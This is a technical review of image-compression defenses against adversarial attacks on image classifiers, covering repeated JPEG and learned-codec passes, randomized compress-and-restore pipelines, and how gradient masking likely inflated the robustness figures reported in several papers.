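Haim and Shocher's remedy is to make the decoder search for a picture that compresses back to the code it received. In all their tests of this method, PSNR stayed the same from the first pass to the fiftieth. The search typically took between 1 and 19 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.1 seconds for ordinary decoding. Repeating compression with such a codec would add no protection against attacks, since the second pass returns the same picture.

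A later pass through an ordinary learned codec can remove some of the perturbation that survived the first, which JPEG at the same quality can't do. But later passes also keep altering the picture. Räber and colleagues show a photograph after three passes. ELIC covered parts of it with black and red artifacts, and HiFiC at its lowest setting made it much brighter and removed most of the color. JPEG at quality 25 blurred it, but it still resembled the original. ELIC looks worse here than its PSNR in the table would suggest, probably because Räber and colleagues used settings with at most 0.14 bits per pixel. The compression studies measured how much clean pictures change, so they don't show whether an adversarial perturbation fades faster than the picture degrades.

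### The gradient through N passes

An attacker who computes gradients through the whole defense has to go back through every pass. Let $z_0 = x$ be the input and $z_i = g(z_{i-1})$ the picture after pass $i$. If $G_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of pass $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J = G_1^{\top} G_2^{\top} \cdots G_N^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_N} J$$

The attacker's gradient through $N$ passes is the classifier's gradient multiplied by one factor for each pass. JPEG's true rounding makes these factors zero. With Shin and Song's cubic substitute for rounding, each coefficient contributes a factor of $3r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the coefficient divided by its quantization step to the nearest whole number. The substitute changes this distance to $r^3$ for the next pass.

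For the quotient of 3.7, the distances are 0.3, then 0.027, then about 0.00002. The first three factors are 0.27, about 0.0022 and about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$, so three passes shrink this coefficient's gradient to about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ of its size. For $N$ passes the product is

$$3^N\, r^{\,3^N - 1}$$

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the gradient collapses very quickly, and it collapses at different speeds for different coefficients.

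| Passes | Quotient 3.6 | Quotient 3.7 | Quotient 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0059 | 0.00059 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |

These figures are an illustration. They follow one coefficient at a time and ignore the conversion to pixels between passes.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack by itself. If every coefficient's gradient shrank by the same factor, PGD would take the same steps. The attack weakens because the gradients shrink by different factors. The gradient at each pixel is a sum of contributions from all the coefficients in its block, so unequal shrinking can change its sign.

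Suppose two coefficients affect the gradient at a pixel, with quotients of 3.7 and 3.6. Without JPEG, the first contributes +5 to the gradient and the second −1. One pass turns these into +1.35 and −0.48, so the sum is still positive. Two passes turn them into +0.0030 and −0.0059, so the sum is negative and PGD moves the pixel in the opposite direction, although the second pass barely changed the image. With more passes, the few coefficients closest to a rounding boundary determine the gradient's sign at nearly every pixel, however little they matter to the classifier.

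Limited numerical precision makes this worse. Neural network software usually works with 32-bit numbers, which are about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart just below 4. After three passes the quotient that began at 3.7 should lie $8 \times 10^{-15}$ below 4. The computer can't represent that difference and stores exactly 4, so the next factor is zero. With 64-bit numbers the same thing happens one pass later. In practice the transforms add small errors, so the remainder may be a tiny random number instead of zero, but then the gradient reflects those errors and not the picture. After a few more passes the product falls below the smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold, about $10^{-45}$, and becomes zero. PGD doesn't move a pixel whose gradient is zero. The attacker could multiply the loss by a huge constant to keep the numbers in range, but that wouldn't repair the distorted weights.

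The conversion to pixels slows the gradient's collapse because it pushes coefficients off the multiples of their table entries again. With a table entry of 20 and whole-number pixels, the typical disturbance of 0.29 gives an average factor of about 0.0006 for each pass after the first. Nine such factors still multiply to roughly $10^{-29}$. Clipping disturbs some blocks more than others, so those blocks may dominate the gradient for reasons unrelated to the classifier. According to Kornia's documentation, a pixel pushed past either end of the range passes no gradient.

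None of this protects the picture, because an attacker can compute the gradient through fewer passes than the defender applies. If the codec is idempotent, one pass produces the same output as fifty, and its gradient is far more informative. Räber and colleagues later tested such attacks in *Keep It Real*. The straight-through version of BPDA also avoids the problem, because it replaces the derivative of each pass with 1, so the product is 1 for any number of passes. For JPEG at a fixed quality setting, the picture resembles the input about as well after fifty passes as after one, so the approximation stays usable.

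It is harder to generalize about learned codecs. Their rounding also has a zero derivative, but attackers usually replace that derivative with 1, which leaves the derivatives of the two networks. These can stretch the gradient in some directions and shrink it in others. If each pass multiplies one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 after one pass to 17 after seven. This is much slower than the collapse in JPEG. But drift also makes the identity a worse substitute with every pass, and HPCM's output after 50 passes was about twice as far from the original as after one. The attacker also needs enough memory to store intermediate results for every pass, and Räber and colleagues couldn't go beyond seven passes with ELIC or HiFiC.

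### When the substitute is itself the defense

The discussion so far assumes that the defender uses real JPEG and the attacker uses a smooth substitute for the gradient. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber and colleagues used Kornia's differentiable codec for the defense as well, so the images that reached the classifier had never gone through ordinary JPEG software. According to Kornia's documentation, the codec's output only approximates that of libjpeg, the standard JPEG software.

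The documentation doesn't give the rounding formula, but it says the codec follows two papers, whose labels match Shin and Song (2017) and Reich and colleagues (2024), *Differentiable JPEG*. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues also cite Shin and Song as the source of their method for obtaining JPEG gradients. The codec therefore probably uses the cubic function, which is a common choice. BasicSR, an image restoration toolkit, contains the same formula. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compared the cubic function with a Fourier series on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the cubic function had lower error at every quality level.

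Even so, a differentiable codec can differ noticeably from real JPEG. Reich and colleagues report that their version came closer to the reference software than the best earlier one, by 3.47 dB on average and by up to 9.51 dB at strong compression. The choice of approximation therefore matters most when a defense relies on low quality settings.

If the defense does use the cubic function, it isn't idempotent even in the ideal case. The earlier example with a table entry of 10 now looks like this:

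| Coefficient before the first pass | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (clean) | 39.73 | 39.9998 | 40.0000 |
| 39 (attacked) | 39.99 | 40.0000 | 40.0000 |
| 34 (attacked) | 30.64 | 30.0026 | 30.0000 |

After one pass, the clean 37 and the attacked 39 still differ by 0.26, whereas real JPEG would have made them equal. In exact arithmetic the difference would never disappear, because the formula can be reversed to get from 39.73 back to 37. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) gives a related reason for keeping real rounding when training a learned codec and replacing only its derivative. If a smooth function replaced rounding in both the forward and backward passes, the decoder might learn to undo it, and the codec would no longer have to discard information.

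Further passes through the cubic codec therefore remove only what real JPEG removes in its first pass. They bring the result closer to that of one real JPEG pass, mostly on the second pass. The coefficient that the attacker moved to 34 ends at 30 with either codec.

The attacker's gradient is also exact in this setting, because the attacker differentiates the same function that processes the picture. It still becomes useless after a few passes, because the cubic function is almost flat near a whole number. But a larger change that pushes the coefficient across a rounding boundary works just as well after fifty passes as after one.

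Accuracy against such an attack can rise with the number of passes because the passes remove more of the perturbation or because the attacker's gradient fails. After the second pass, the values that started at 37 (clean) and 39 (attacked) differ by only 0.0002. Apart from clipping and the color channels, later passes therefore have almost nothing left to remove. If accuracy keeps rising beyond the first few passes, the failing gradient is the more likely explanation.

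## 2022: random JPEG passes with restoration in between

Repeating JPEG compression at the same quality has little effect because the first pass has already done most of the rounding, so something has to change between passes for later ones to matter. In *(Compress and Restore)N*, Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues (2023) drew a new quality factor for every pass and, after each pass, ran the image through a neural network that repairs JPEG damage. Their paper, online since March 2022, reports 86.5% accuracy for ResNet50 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 against an attacker who knew the defense. Later attacks reduced accuracy with a single JPEG pass to under 1% at that budget.

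### One round

One round of the defense has three steps:

1. Draw a quality factor at random between 20 and 60.
2. Compress and decompress the picture with JPEG at that quality.
3. Run the result through a restoration network. The defender has three of these, for qualities 20, 40 and 60, and uses the one closest to the quality just drawn.

The defender repeats the round $N$ times with fresh draws and then gives the picture to an unmodified classifier. In the main experiments $N$ was 3. With $g_q$ for a JPEG pass at quality $q$ and $r_q$ for the network that goes with it, the defended system computes

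$$f\big(r_{q_3}(g_{q_3}(r_{q_2}(g_{q_2}(r_{q_1}(g_{q_1}(x))))))\big)$$

The restoration network, AR-GAN, comes from earlier work by Galteri, one of the four authors. It is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator learns to reconstruct the original picture from a JPEG, while the discriminator learns to tell restored pictures from real ones. The generator predicts only the correction, and a direct connection adds this to the JPEG picture, which makes training faster and more stable. Ferrari and colleagues trained each generator for 20 epochs on patches of 256 by 256 pixels from DIV2K, a collection of photographs. They used no adversarial pictures, so the networks learned to undo JPEG's blocks and blur but were not trained to remove a perturbation that survives compression.

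Strong compression hinders BPDA because the identity function approximates it poorly, but it also badly degrades the picture. *Feature Distillation* (2018) reports that lowering the JPEG quality from 75 to 10 raised accuracy under BPDA from 0% to 45%. At quality 10, accuracy on clean pictures was 61%, compared with 78% without JPEG. Restoration repairs some of this damage after each pass, so the next pass starts from a nearly normal photograph. It also moves the JPEG coefficients off their rounded values, so the next pass rounds them again.

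Even with restoration, JPEG qualities of 5 or 10 reduced accuracy on clean pictures too much, so Ferrari and colleagues rejected those settings. With qualities between 20 and 60, the full defense labeled 98.8% of the clean test pictures correctly, compared with 99.4% for one plain JPEG pass at quality 40.

Both percentages look high because the test set contained only pictures that the undefended classifier already labeled correctly, but they are still surprising. In Shin and Song's experiment, ResNet50 kept at most 92% of its correct labels after JPEG compression at quality 50, while Ferrari and colleagues reported almost no loss at a lower quality. Larger pictures or different preprocessing could explain the gap, and either would make their accuracies hard to compare with those of other studies.

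### The argument against BPDA

Ferrari and colleagues designed the defense to resist BPDA, and they write that they embrace gradient obfuscation, which others call gradient masking. They accept that BPDA defeats non-differentiable steps, randomness and long chains of computation when a defense relies on only one of them, but they expect the combination to resist it. JPEG's rounding blocks the gradient, the random quality changes it from step to step, and three rounds of restoration act like one very deep network.

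Ferrari and colleagues emphasize the changing restoration networks most. An attacker can handle random JPEG quality with EOT, because JPEG is deterministic once the quality is fixed. But changing the quality can also change the restoration network's weights. They treat each network as a separate distribution of images and argue that the attacker would have to estimate an expectation over several distributions at once, which they consider too hard to do well.

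The mathematics gives little support for that last step. Choosing a quality also chooses the network, so the whole defense still has one distribution of draws, and EOT needs only the ability to sample from it. If BPDA replaces the derivative of each JPEG pass with 1, the gradient for one draw is

$$\nabla_x J \approx R_1^{\top} R_2^{\top} R_3^{\top}\, \nabla_z J$$

where $R_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network used in round $i$ and $z$ is the picture that reaches the classifier. The attacker averages this over draws as usual. Changing the weights can make the gradients vary more, so that the attacker needs more samples, but it doesn't make the average undefined. There are also only 27 possible sequences of three networks, few enough to go through them all.

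The earlier paper *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* combined a random operation with a non-differentiable compression step, and one version compressed the image three times in a row. It similarly assumed that the attacker could average only over the random part and would have to try the resulting images against the compression one at a time. Ferrari and colleagues' attack on their own defense applies BPDA inside every draw and averages the results, which shows that this assumption was too optimistic.

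Their second aim was to make successful attacks visible. They conceded that adversarial pictures still exist among the outputs of their networks, but expected an attacker to need heavy distortion to find them. In their examples, the noise is stronger than in an attack on plain JPEG and contains small cross-shaped patterns. However, these examples come from one particular attack, and a better one might need less distortion.

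### Randomness did most of the work

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, and three classifiers. The attacker knew all the weights, including those of the restoration networks. In the table, the first number in each pair is accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and the second is accuracy at 16/255. All versions use three rounds.

| Defense and attack | ResNet50 (%) | DenseNet (%) | MobileNet (%) |
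|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quality 40, EOT with BPDA | 31.7 / 8.9 | 28.4 / 8.6 | 24.9 / 6.3 |
| Random quality, EOT with BPDA | 91.4 / 77.7 | 90.1 / 77.4 | 87.4 / 74.4 |
| Random quality, BPDA with one draw per step | 86.5 / 60.1 | 87.2 / 56.9 | 84.1 / 57.1 |
| Random quality, identity for JPEG and the networks | 89.2 / 66.3 | 89.5 / 62.8 | 88.9 / 72.5 |

With a fixed quality, the ten draws that EOT averages are identical, so the attack in the first row is equivalent to ordinary BPDA. The difference between the first and third rows is the gain from randomness on ResNet50, about 55 points at 8/255 and 51 at 16/255.

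Repetition contributed much less. In separate tests on 200 pictures, three plain JPEG passes at quality 40 did no better than one. With restoration after each pass, more rounds at quality 40 helped slightly, but accuracy at 8/255 was still about 25%. Drawing the quality at random helped even without restoration, though not enough to make JPEG a usable defense. The full defense reached 80.3% at 8/255 and 59.4% at 16/255 on the same pictures. The randomized defense always used three rounds in the main comparison, so that comparison doesn't show how it would have done with one.

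The experiments also don't separate the effect of random quality from that of changing weights, which Ferrari and colleagues call fundamental to the result. They write that they could not randomize the quality without changing networks, because each network was trained for one quality. But their defense already uses the network for quality 40 on pictures compressed at any quality from 31 to 49. They could have varied the quality within that range while keeping the weights fixed.

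Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *ComDefend*, had tried a single learned pass of compression and reconstruction. One nine-layer network reduces each pixel from 24 bits to 12, and a second nine-layer network rebuilds the picture. They trained both on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and added noise to the code during training, which pushed the networks toward binary codes that survive disturbance. On ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, ResNet101 with ComDefend kept 56% accuracy under FGSM but only 12% under iterated FGSM. Other groups found it similarly weak against iterated attacks. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, measured 2.8% on ImageNet under PGD at the same budget, although their attacker didn't know about ComDefend, and *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022) reports 7% for another classifier. Mahmood, van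 Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, attacked it on CIFAR-10 without access to any weights, by training a copy on labels that the defended system returned, and found that it did about as well as no defense. ComDefend's weakness fits the low accuracy of Ferrari and colleagues' defense at a fixed quality, since in both cases the attacker faces networks that stay the same.

### Attacks that stop early, and attacks without gradients

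Two further attacks on the full defense measure a perturbation's size by its total energy instead of its largest change. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the label, ResNet50 had 96.2% accuracy with the full defense at the larger of two size limits, compared with 33.9% with plain JPEG at quality 40. Under DeepFool, it had 88.8% accuracy with the full defense, compared with 12.2% with plain JPEG.

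DeepFool's result for plain JPEG suggests that the attack took the compression into account. In the SHIELD tests, where the attack did not, plain JPEG lost almost no accuracy. But DeepFool is a poor test of a random defense, because it stops just across the decision boundary, and a new random choice of JPEG qualities can push the image back. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a milder form of the same problem, because it balances success against keeping the perturbation small.

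Ferrari and colleagues also ran two attacks that use only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Such attacks are valuable in principle because gradient masking can't interfere with them. NAttack searches for a distribution of perturbations whose samples are likely to fool the classifier. With 100 samples in each of up to 300 iterations, it left the defended ResNet50 with 97.2% accuracy at 8/255 and 95.8% at 16/255. Square Attack makes random changes to square regions and keeps those that help. After 5,000 queries, it left accuracy at 98.3% or 94.4%, depending on the permitted perturbation size. Both attacks reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%.

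A common check for gradient masking is whether gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones, and here they do. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) treats the same pattern as confirmation that its defense doesn't mask gradients. The check is weak for a random defense, because randomness can spoil both kinds of attack. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, compares the output before and after each change to the image. Because the JPEG quality is redrawn at random, the output also varies for reasons unrelated to the change, so the attack may keep useless changes and discard useful ones. Mahmood and colleagues left such attacks out of their study because even slight randomness makes them perform badly.

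An attacker can counter the randomness by sending the same picture several times and averaging the answers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested this on defenses that add randomness inside the classifier. Averaging five or ten answers weakened the protection even when the total number of queries stayed the same. Ferrari and colleagues report no such test, so their accuracies under NAttack and Square Attack may be high largely because those attacks didn't account for the randomness.

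### How hard did the attacker try?

The BPDA tests were thorough on two points. The attacker averaged over ten random draws at each step, and computed real gradients through the restoration networks while approximating only JPEG with the identity. Replacing the networks with the identity as well made the attack weaker (last row of the table).

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports the same ordering for attacks on Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense that applies randomly selected image operations in random order. On Imagenette images with a budget of 16/255, an attack that used the identity for every operation left 36% accuracy. An attack that used exact gradients where they existed and trained substitutes elsewhere left 25%. The attack in the original BaRT evaluation, which used trained substitutes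 for nearly every operation, left 52%.

The result for EOT is harder to accept. Averaging gradients over ten draws made the attack on ResNet50 weaker than using one, by 5 points at 8/255 and nearly 18 at 16/255, and the other two classifiers show the same pattern. Ferrari and colleagues say this supports their claim that changing the networks makes the expectation hard to estimate. But the average of ten independent gradients has the same expected value as one of them and a tenth of the variance, so it can't be a worse estimate of the gradient of the average loss. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness* also found that averaging didn't help, and concluded that single gradients were already reliable. That would explain why averaging made no difference there, but not why it weakened the attack by nearly 18 points here.

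The odd ordering may be due to the way the attack ended. Ferrari and colleagues write that they let gradient attacks run until the perturbation reached the budget, whereas standard PGD clips the perturbation at that point and keeps improving it. In the 200-picture tests, a step was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every step has that size, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches a budget of 8/255 after about 31 steps. Averaged gradients agree better from one step to the next, so the perturbation would reach the budget sooner and the attack would stop earlier. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, both attacks were weaker than they needed to be.

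Ferrari and colleagues report results only for ten draws, which may also be too few. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the usual range and argues that attackers must use enough draws to approximate the defense's average output accurately. How many that takes depends on the defense. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), whose defense switches randomly between parts of a classifier, found no significant gain beyond ten. In *DRIFT* (2025), with a different random defense, increasing the draws from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by a further 6 points at 8/255.

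The number of attack iterations also matters. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) attacked several defenses on 100 ImageNet pictures and eventually broke all of them. The attack needed fewer than 20 iterations to produce a confident wrong label when the defense had no randomness, but 140 iterations to reach a lower level of confidence against one random defense.

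The most relevant warning comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, who tuned a defense made of random image operations to be as robust as possible. They used only differentiable operations so that the attacker would have exact gradients. On Imagenette with a budget of 16/255, the defense kept 70.8% accuracy under an ordinary EOT attack. When they changed the attack's loss function and optimizer, in part to cope with gradients that vary from draw to draw, the same defense's accuracy fell to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 these changes lowered accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%, so a stronger attack doesn't always reveal a large hidden weakness. But the 70.8% on Imagenette was almost useless as a measure of that defense's robustness, and it is close to the 77.7% that Ferrari and colleagues report under an EOT attack at the same budget.

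Their own paper cites evidence that an ensemble of defenses is not much stronger than its strongest member, which is another reason for doubt. Mahmood and colleagues describe another study that found something similar for combinations of weak defenses. At quality 40, the fixed version kept 31.7% at 8/255. A lower fixed quality might do better, but a jump to 86.5% from mixing qualities would be a striking exception to that evidence. SHIELD also combined random qualities with several sets of weights, and averaging over both was enough to break it. However, SHIELD's four networks all vote on every picture, whereas here each round uses one network chosen at random.

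Some of the protection may be real, because the perturbation has to work on a draw that the attacker hasn't seen, and perhaps no single perturbation within the budget works on most draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues this about purification with diffusion models. It found that an EOT gradient matched the true gradient for a given draw only slightly better than a gradient computed for a different draw did. Attacking such a defense is therefore like computing an attack on one network and using it against another, which often fails. Three restoration networks, all trained on the same photographs to undo the same kind of damage, probably differ less from each other than those two networks would.

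Ferrari and colleagues report no attack that computes gradients through fewer rounds than the defender applies. Such an attack would shorten the chain of gradients and remove most of the randomness. If JPEG qualities are whole numbers, three rounds allow 68,921 sequences of qualities but one round allows only 41, so an attacker using one round could average over all 41 instead of sampling ten. It is not known whether the resulting perturbation would survive the other two rounds. No independent team appears to have published an evaluation of this defense, so its high accuracies have been measured only against attacks that its inventors chose.

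## April 2025: up to fifty passes, and a claim of strong protection

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber and colleagues ran the same codec up to fifty times, without the random qualities or the restoration networks. Their attacker computed gradients through the whole defense. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, ResNet50 labeled 21% of the Imagenette pictures correctly after one JPEG pass, 93% after five and 98% after ten.

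A gain of this size is surprising because a second JPEG pass at the same quality barely changes the picture. Four months later, in *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to gradient masking. The April tables already contained much of the evidence for that explanation.

### Codecs, classifiers and attack

The title refers to learned codecs that aim to keep what people notice in a picture. Räber and colleagues started from a finding by Andrew Ilyas and others that classifiers rely partly on fragile patterns, which adversarial images exploit. A codec designed around human perception might discard these patterns without adding JPEG's blur and blocks.

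They compared JPEG at quality 25 with HiFiC and ELIC, using weights that others had trained. HiFiC's training rewards outputs that resemble natural pictures, while ELIC's rewards closeness to the original. HiFiC had three settings (low, medium and high) and ELIC had six, numbered from 0004 to 0450. Higher settings keep more of the picture. The one-pass tests used HiFiC low and ELIC 0016, which produce about the same number of bits per pixel.

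The classifiers were ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits each picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches. Without a defense or an attack, both correctly labeled more than 99% of the 3,925 Imagenette pictures and about 80% of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. The main attack was iterated FGSM with ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. In every test of repeated compression, the attacker computed gradients through exactly as many passes as the defender applied.

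### Results for one pass

The table shows accuracy on Imagenette under defense-unaware and defense-aware iterated FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet50, unaware | ResNet50, aware | ViT, unaware | ViT, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.0 | – | 0.6 | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98.5 | 21.0 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| ELIC 0016 | 98.1 | 29.3 | 96.8 | 19.6 |
| HiFiC low | 96.2 | 20.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |

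Against the unaware attack, the learned codecs protected ViT far better than JPEG did. Räber and colleagues concluded that learned compression is the better defense. Most of that advantage disappeared once the attacker accounted for the codec, though ELIC kept a lead. Under the aware attack at 4/255, ResNet50's accuracy was 54% with ELIC, 38% with HiFiC and 29% with JPEG.

These results don't clearly support the idea that human alignment provides the protection. HiFiC is the codec trained to produce natural-looking pictures, yet ELIC did better against the aware attack with both classifiers.

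JPEG quality had little effect on the aware attack. Across eight quality settings from 5 to 95, ResNet50's accuracy at 8/255 stayed between 9% and 22%. Quality mattered much more against the unaware attack, where accuracy was 15% at quality 95, 82% at quality 75 and more than 92% at every lower setting.

Räber and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, with limits on the total size of the perturbation. Under the aware version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, ResNet50 kept 60% accuracy with HiFiC at the largest limit, compared with 28% with JPEG and 23% with ELIC. They took this as a sign that HiFiC is more robust.

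The comparison is probably unfair to ELIC, which seems to have been tested at a mild setting while HiFiC was tested at its strongest. Clean accuracy with ELIC was 99.8% in this test, which matches its two mildest settings rather than the 98.3% of ELIC 0016, while HiFiC's figure matches its strongest setting. Doubling the attack's size limit from 16 to 32 left accuracy unchanged with all three codecs.

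DeepFool's results are even harder to interpret. At the largest limit, the undefended ResNet50 kept 44% accuracy, but the same network behind JPEG kept only 16%. Iterated FGSM had already fooled the undefended network easily, so DeepFool must have failed to find many adversarial images. Räber and colleagues did no further experiments with these two attacks, which took longer to run and had more settings to tune.

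### Results for repeated passes

The next table shows ResNet50's accuracy on Imagenette, both on clean images and under the aware attack, again with a budget of 8/255. The figures for one pass differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

| Passes | JPEG: clean / attacked (%) | HiFiC: clean / attacked (%) | ELIC: clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 / 21.1 | 99.5 / 16.2 | 99.8 / 11.0 |
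| 2 | 99.4 / 36.8 | 99.3 / 18.2 | 99.8 / 13.4 |
| 3 | 99.4 / 75.4 | 99.0 / 21.1 | 99.7 / 15.5 |
| 4 | 99.4 / 88.0 | 98.9 / 24.5 | 99.7 / 18.9 |
| 5 | 99.4 / 92.7 | 98.9 / 28.4 | 99.8 / 23.1 |
| 6 | 99.4 / 94.9 | 98.9 / 32.9 | 99.7 / 30.1 |
| 7 | 99.4 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 38.5 | 99.8 / 41.0 |
| 10 | 99.4 / 97.8 | – | – |
| 20 | 99.4 / 98.9 | – | – |
| 50 | 99.4 / 99.0 | – | – |

JPEG's accuracy under attack came within half a point of its clean accuracy. HiFiC and ELIC also improved with every pass but reached only about 40% after seven, when memory for the gradients ran out.

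The original captions don't give the HiFiC and ELIC settings, but the one-pass results show which were used. HiFiC's results match its medium setting, which had 99.5% clean accuracy and 15.8% accuracy at 8/255 in the earlier tests. ELIC's results match its 0450 setting, which had 99.8% clean accuracy and 11.1% at 8/255, whereas its 0016 setting would have started from about 29% at 8/255. So the repeated tests in the table used milder compression (0.43 bits per pixel for HiFiC and 0.69 for ELIC) than the main one-pass tests (about 0.15 for both).

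Räber and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of seven ELIC passes. They write in one place that the passes bring accuracy under attack close to clean accuracy, and in another that they bring it to about 40%. The table supports the lower figure, with 41.0% under attack and 99.8% without. The more favorable statement refers to a graph for ELIC 0016, and no table covers that setting beyond one pass. Even if the graph is right, the gap narrows partly because repeated passes through ELIC 0016 also lowered clean accuracy, as the paper reports.

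The original tables have a further column labelled as a budget of 16/255, but the attacks in it probably used 12/255. After one pass, the column lists 16.9% for JPEG, 10.1% for HiFiC and 6.8% for ELIC. The earlier tests of the same settings at 12/255 gave 16.9%, 10.6% and 7.3%. These differences are no larger than those between the two sets of runs at 8/255.

### Fifty passes on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Räber and colleagues repeated only JPEG. They first tried up to ten passes at seven quality settings from 10 to 95, with both classifiers. Accuracy under attack rose again, but it did not approach clean accuracy within ten passes at any setting. They concluded that a task with 1,000 classes needs more passes, and continued to fifty passes at qualities 10 and 95.

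At quality 10, accuracy under attack seemed to level off, but at a lower ceiling because such strong compression reduces clean accuracy. At quality 95, accuracy under attack rose more slowly and was still rising at the fiftieth pass. Clean accuracy depended mainly on the quality setting and hardly at all on the number of passes.

These results are less precise than those for Imagenette. Räber and colleagues published them as graphs without a table and didn't state the perturbation budget. Some of the early points also come from different random subsets of ImageNet, which made the curves jagged, so small differences between neighboring points mean little.

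### What repetition costs

Repeated JPEG compression at quality 25 barely reduced clean accuracy on Imagenette. Among the learned codecs, HiFiC low reduced it so quickly that Räber and colleagues called the setting unusable for repeated compression, while ELIC 0016 reduced it more slowly. Both settings also visibly damaged a photograph after three passes. The milder settings in the table preserved clean accuracy but gave the classifier less protection to begin with.

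Time was a smaller problem. Räber and colleagues didn't time repeated JPEG, but the first pass added 3 milliseconds per picture. If each later pass adds the same, ten passes would bring the total to about 35 milliseconds, roughly the time for five passes through a learned codec. Fifty passes would bring it to about 155 milliseconds, which would still be practical for many uses.

### The conclusion Räber and colleagues drew

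Räber and colleagues concluded that sequential compression "significantly enhances defense effectiveness" and that JPEG offers the most practical balance between robustness and image quality over many passes. They acknowledged that an attacker who computes or approximates the codec's gradient weakens all these defenses, but still said the defenses offer "meaningful protection." Because the tests of repeated compression already used an attacker who knew about the defense, a reader could easily take the 98% result after ten passes as evidence that repetition overcomes this weakness.

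The one limitation they discuss is that they used only gradient-based attacks. They suggest that later work test gradient-free attacks and combine compression with other defenses.

### Signs that the attack was failing

Repetition helped JPEG far more than the learned codecs, although Räber and colleagues had ranked JPEG below them for a single pass. By the fifth pass, JPEG had gained 72 points and each learned codec about 12. If later passes worked by removing the perturbation, one would expect the learned codecs to gain more, because they keep changing the picture, while JPEG at a fixed quality hardly changes it further.

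The results also conflict with those of Ferrari and colleagues, who found that three plain JPEG passes at quality 40 did no better than one. In the new tests, three passes at quality 25 raised accuracy from 21% to 75%. The two studies used different quality settings and pictures, and their attackers also obtained gradients in different ways. Ferrari and colleagues replaced JPEG's derivative with the identity, whereas Räber and colleagues multiplied the derivatives of all the passes together, which can produce a gradient close to zero.

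The third pass brought the largest gain, 39 points. If Kornia's codec uses the cubic substitute for rounding, some of the gain from the second pass may be real, but the third pass has almost nothing left to remove.

With the learned codecs, however, nearly every pass added more accuracy than the one before. ELIC gained about 2 points from the second pass and 11 from the seventh. If each pass removed a share of the remaining perturbation, later passes would have less to remove. But accuracy need not rise in proportion to the amount removed, so the learned codecs might still have provided some real protection.

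Testing larger budgets is another way to check for masking. The table shows JPEG's accuracy on Imagenette under the aware attack, with the last column's label corrected.

| JPEG passes | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | Probably 12/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| 10 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| 50 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Tripling the budget lowered accuracy by 12 points with one pass, or about two fifths of what was left, but by less than half a point with fifty passes. At 8/255, accuracy after fifty passes was 99.4% on clean pictures and 99.0% under attack, so the attack reduced the number of correctly classified pictures by only about 16 out of 3,925.

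The attack through fifty passes did slightly worse than an attack that ignored JPEG, even though its attacker knew everything about the defense and could also have ignored the codec. ResNet50 kept 99.0% accuracy against the attack through fifty passes and 98.5% against the one that ignored JPEG, which faced a single pass. The numbers of passes differ, but fifty passes at a fixed quality produce nearly the same picture as the first few.

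The results at quality 95 are also difficult to explain as purification. On Imagenette, one pass at that quality left only 15% accuracy even when the attacker ignored JPEG, because the rounding is too fine to remove much of the perturbation. Further passes at the same quality should remove little more, yet on ImageNet, accuracy against an attacker who accounted for every pass was still rising at fifty passes.

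The attack used only ten steps, which is few against a defense with weak or misleading gradients. The single-pass figures probably overstate robustness too, since the stronger attacks in *Keep It Real* brought accuracy close to zero for a single JPEG pass on ImageNet. With fifty passes, more steps might not have helped much, because an attacker can't follow a gradient that has vanished.

A gradient-free attack would have avoided that problem. It would also have been more informative here than against Ferrari and colleagues' random defense, because repeated JPEG compression at a fixed quality always produces the same output for the same picture.

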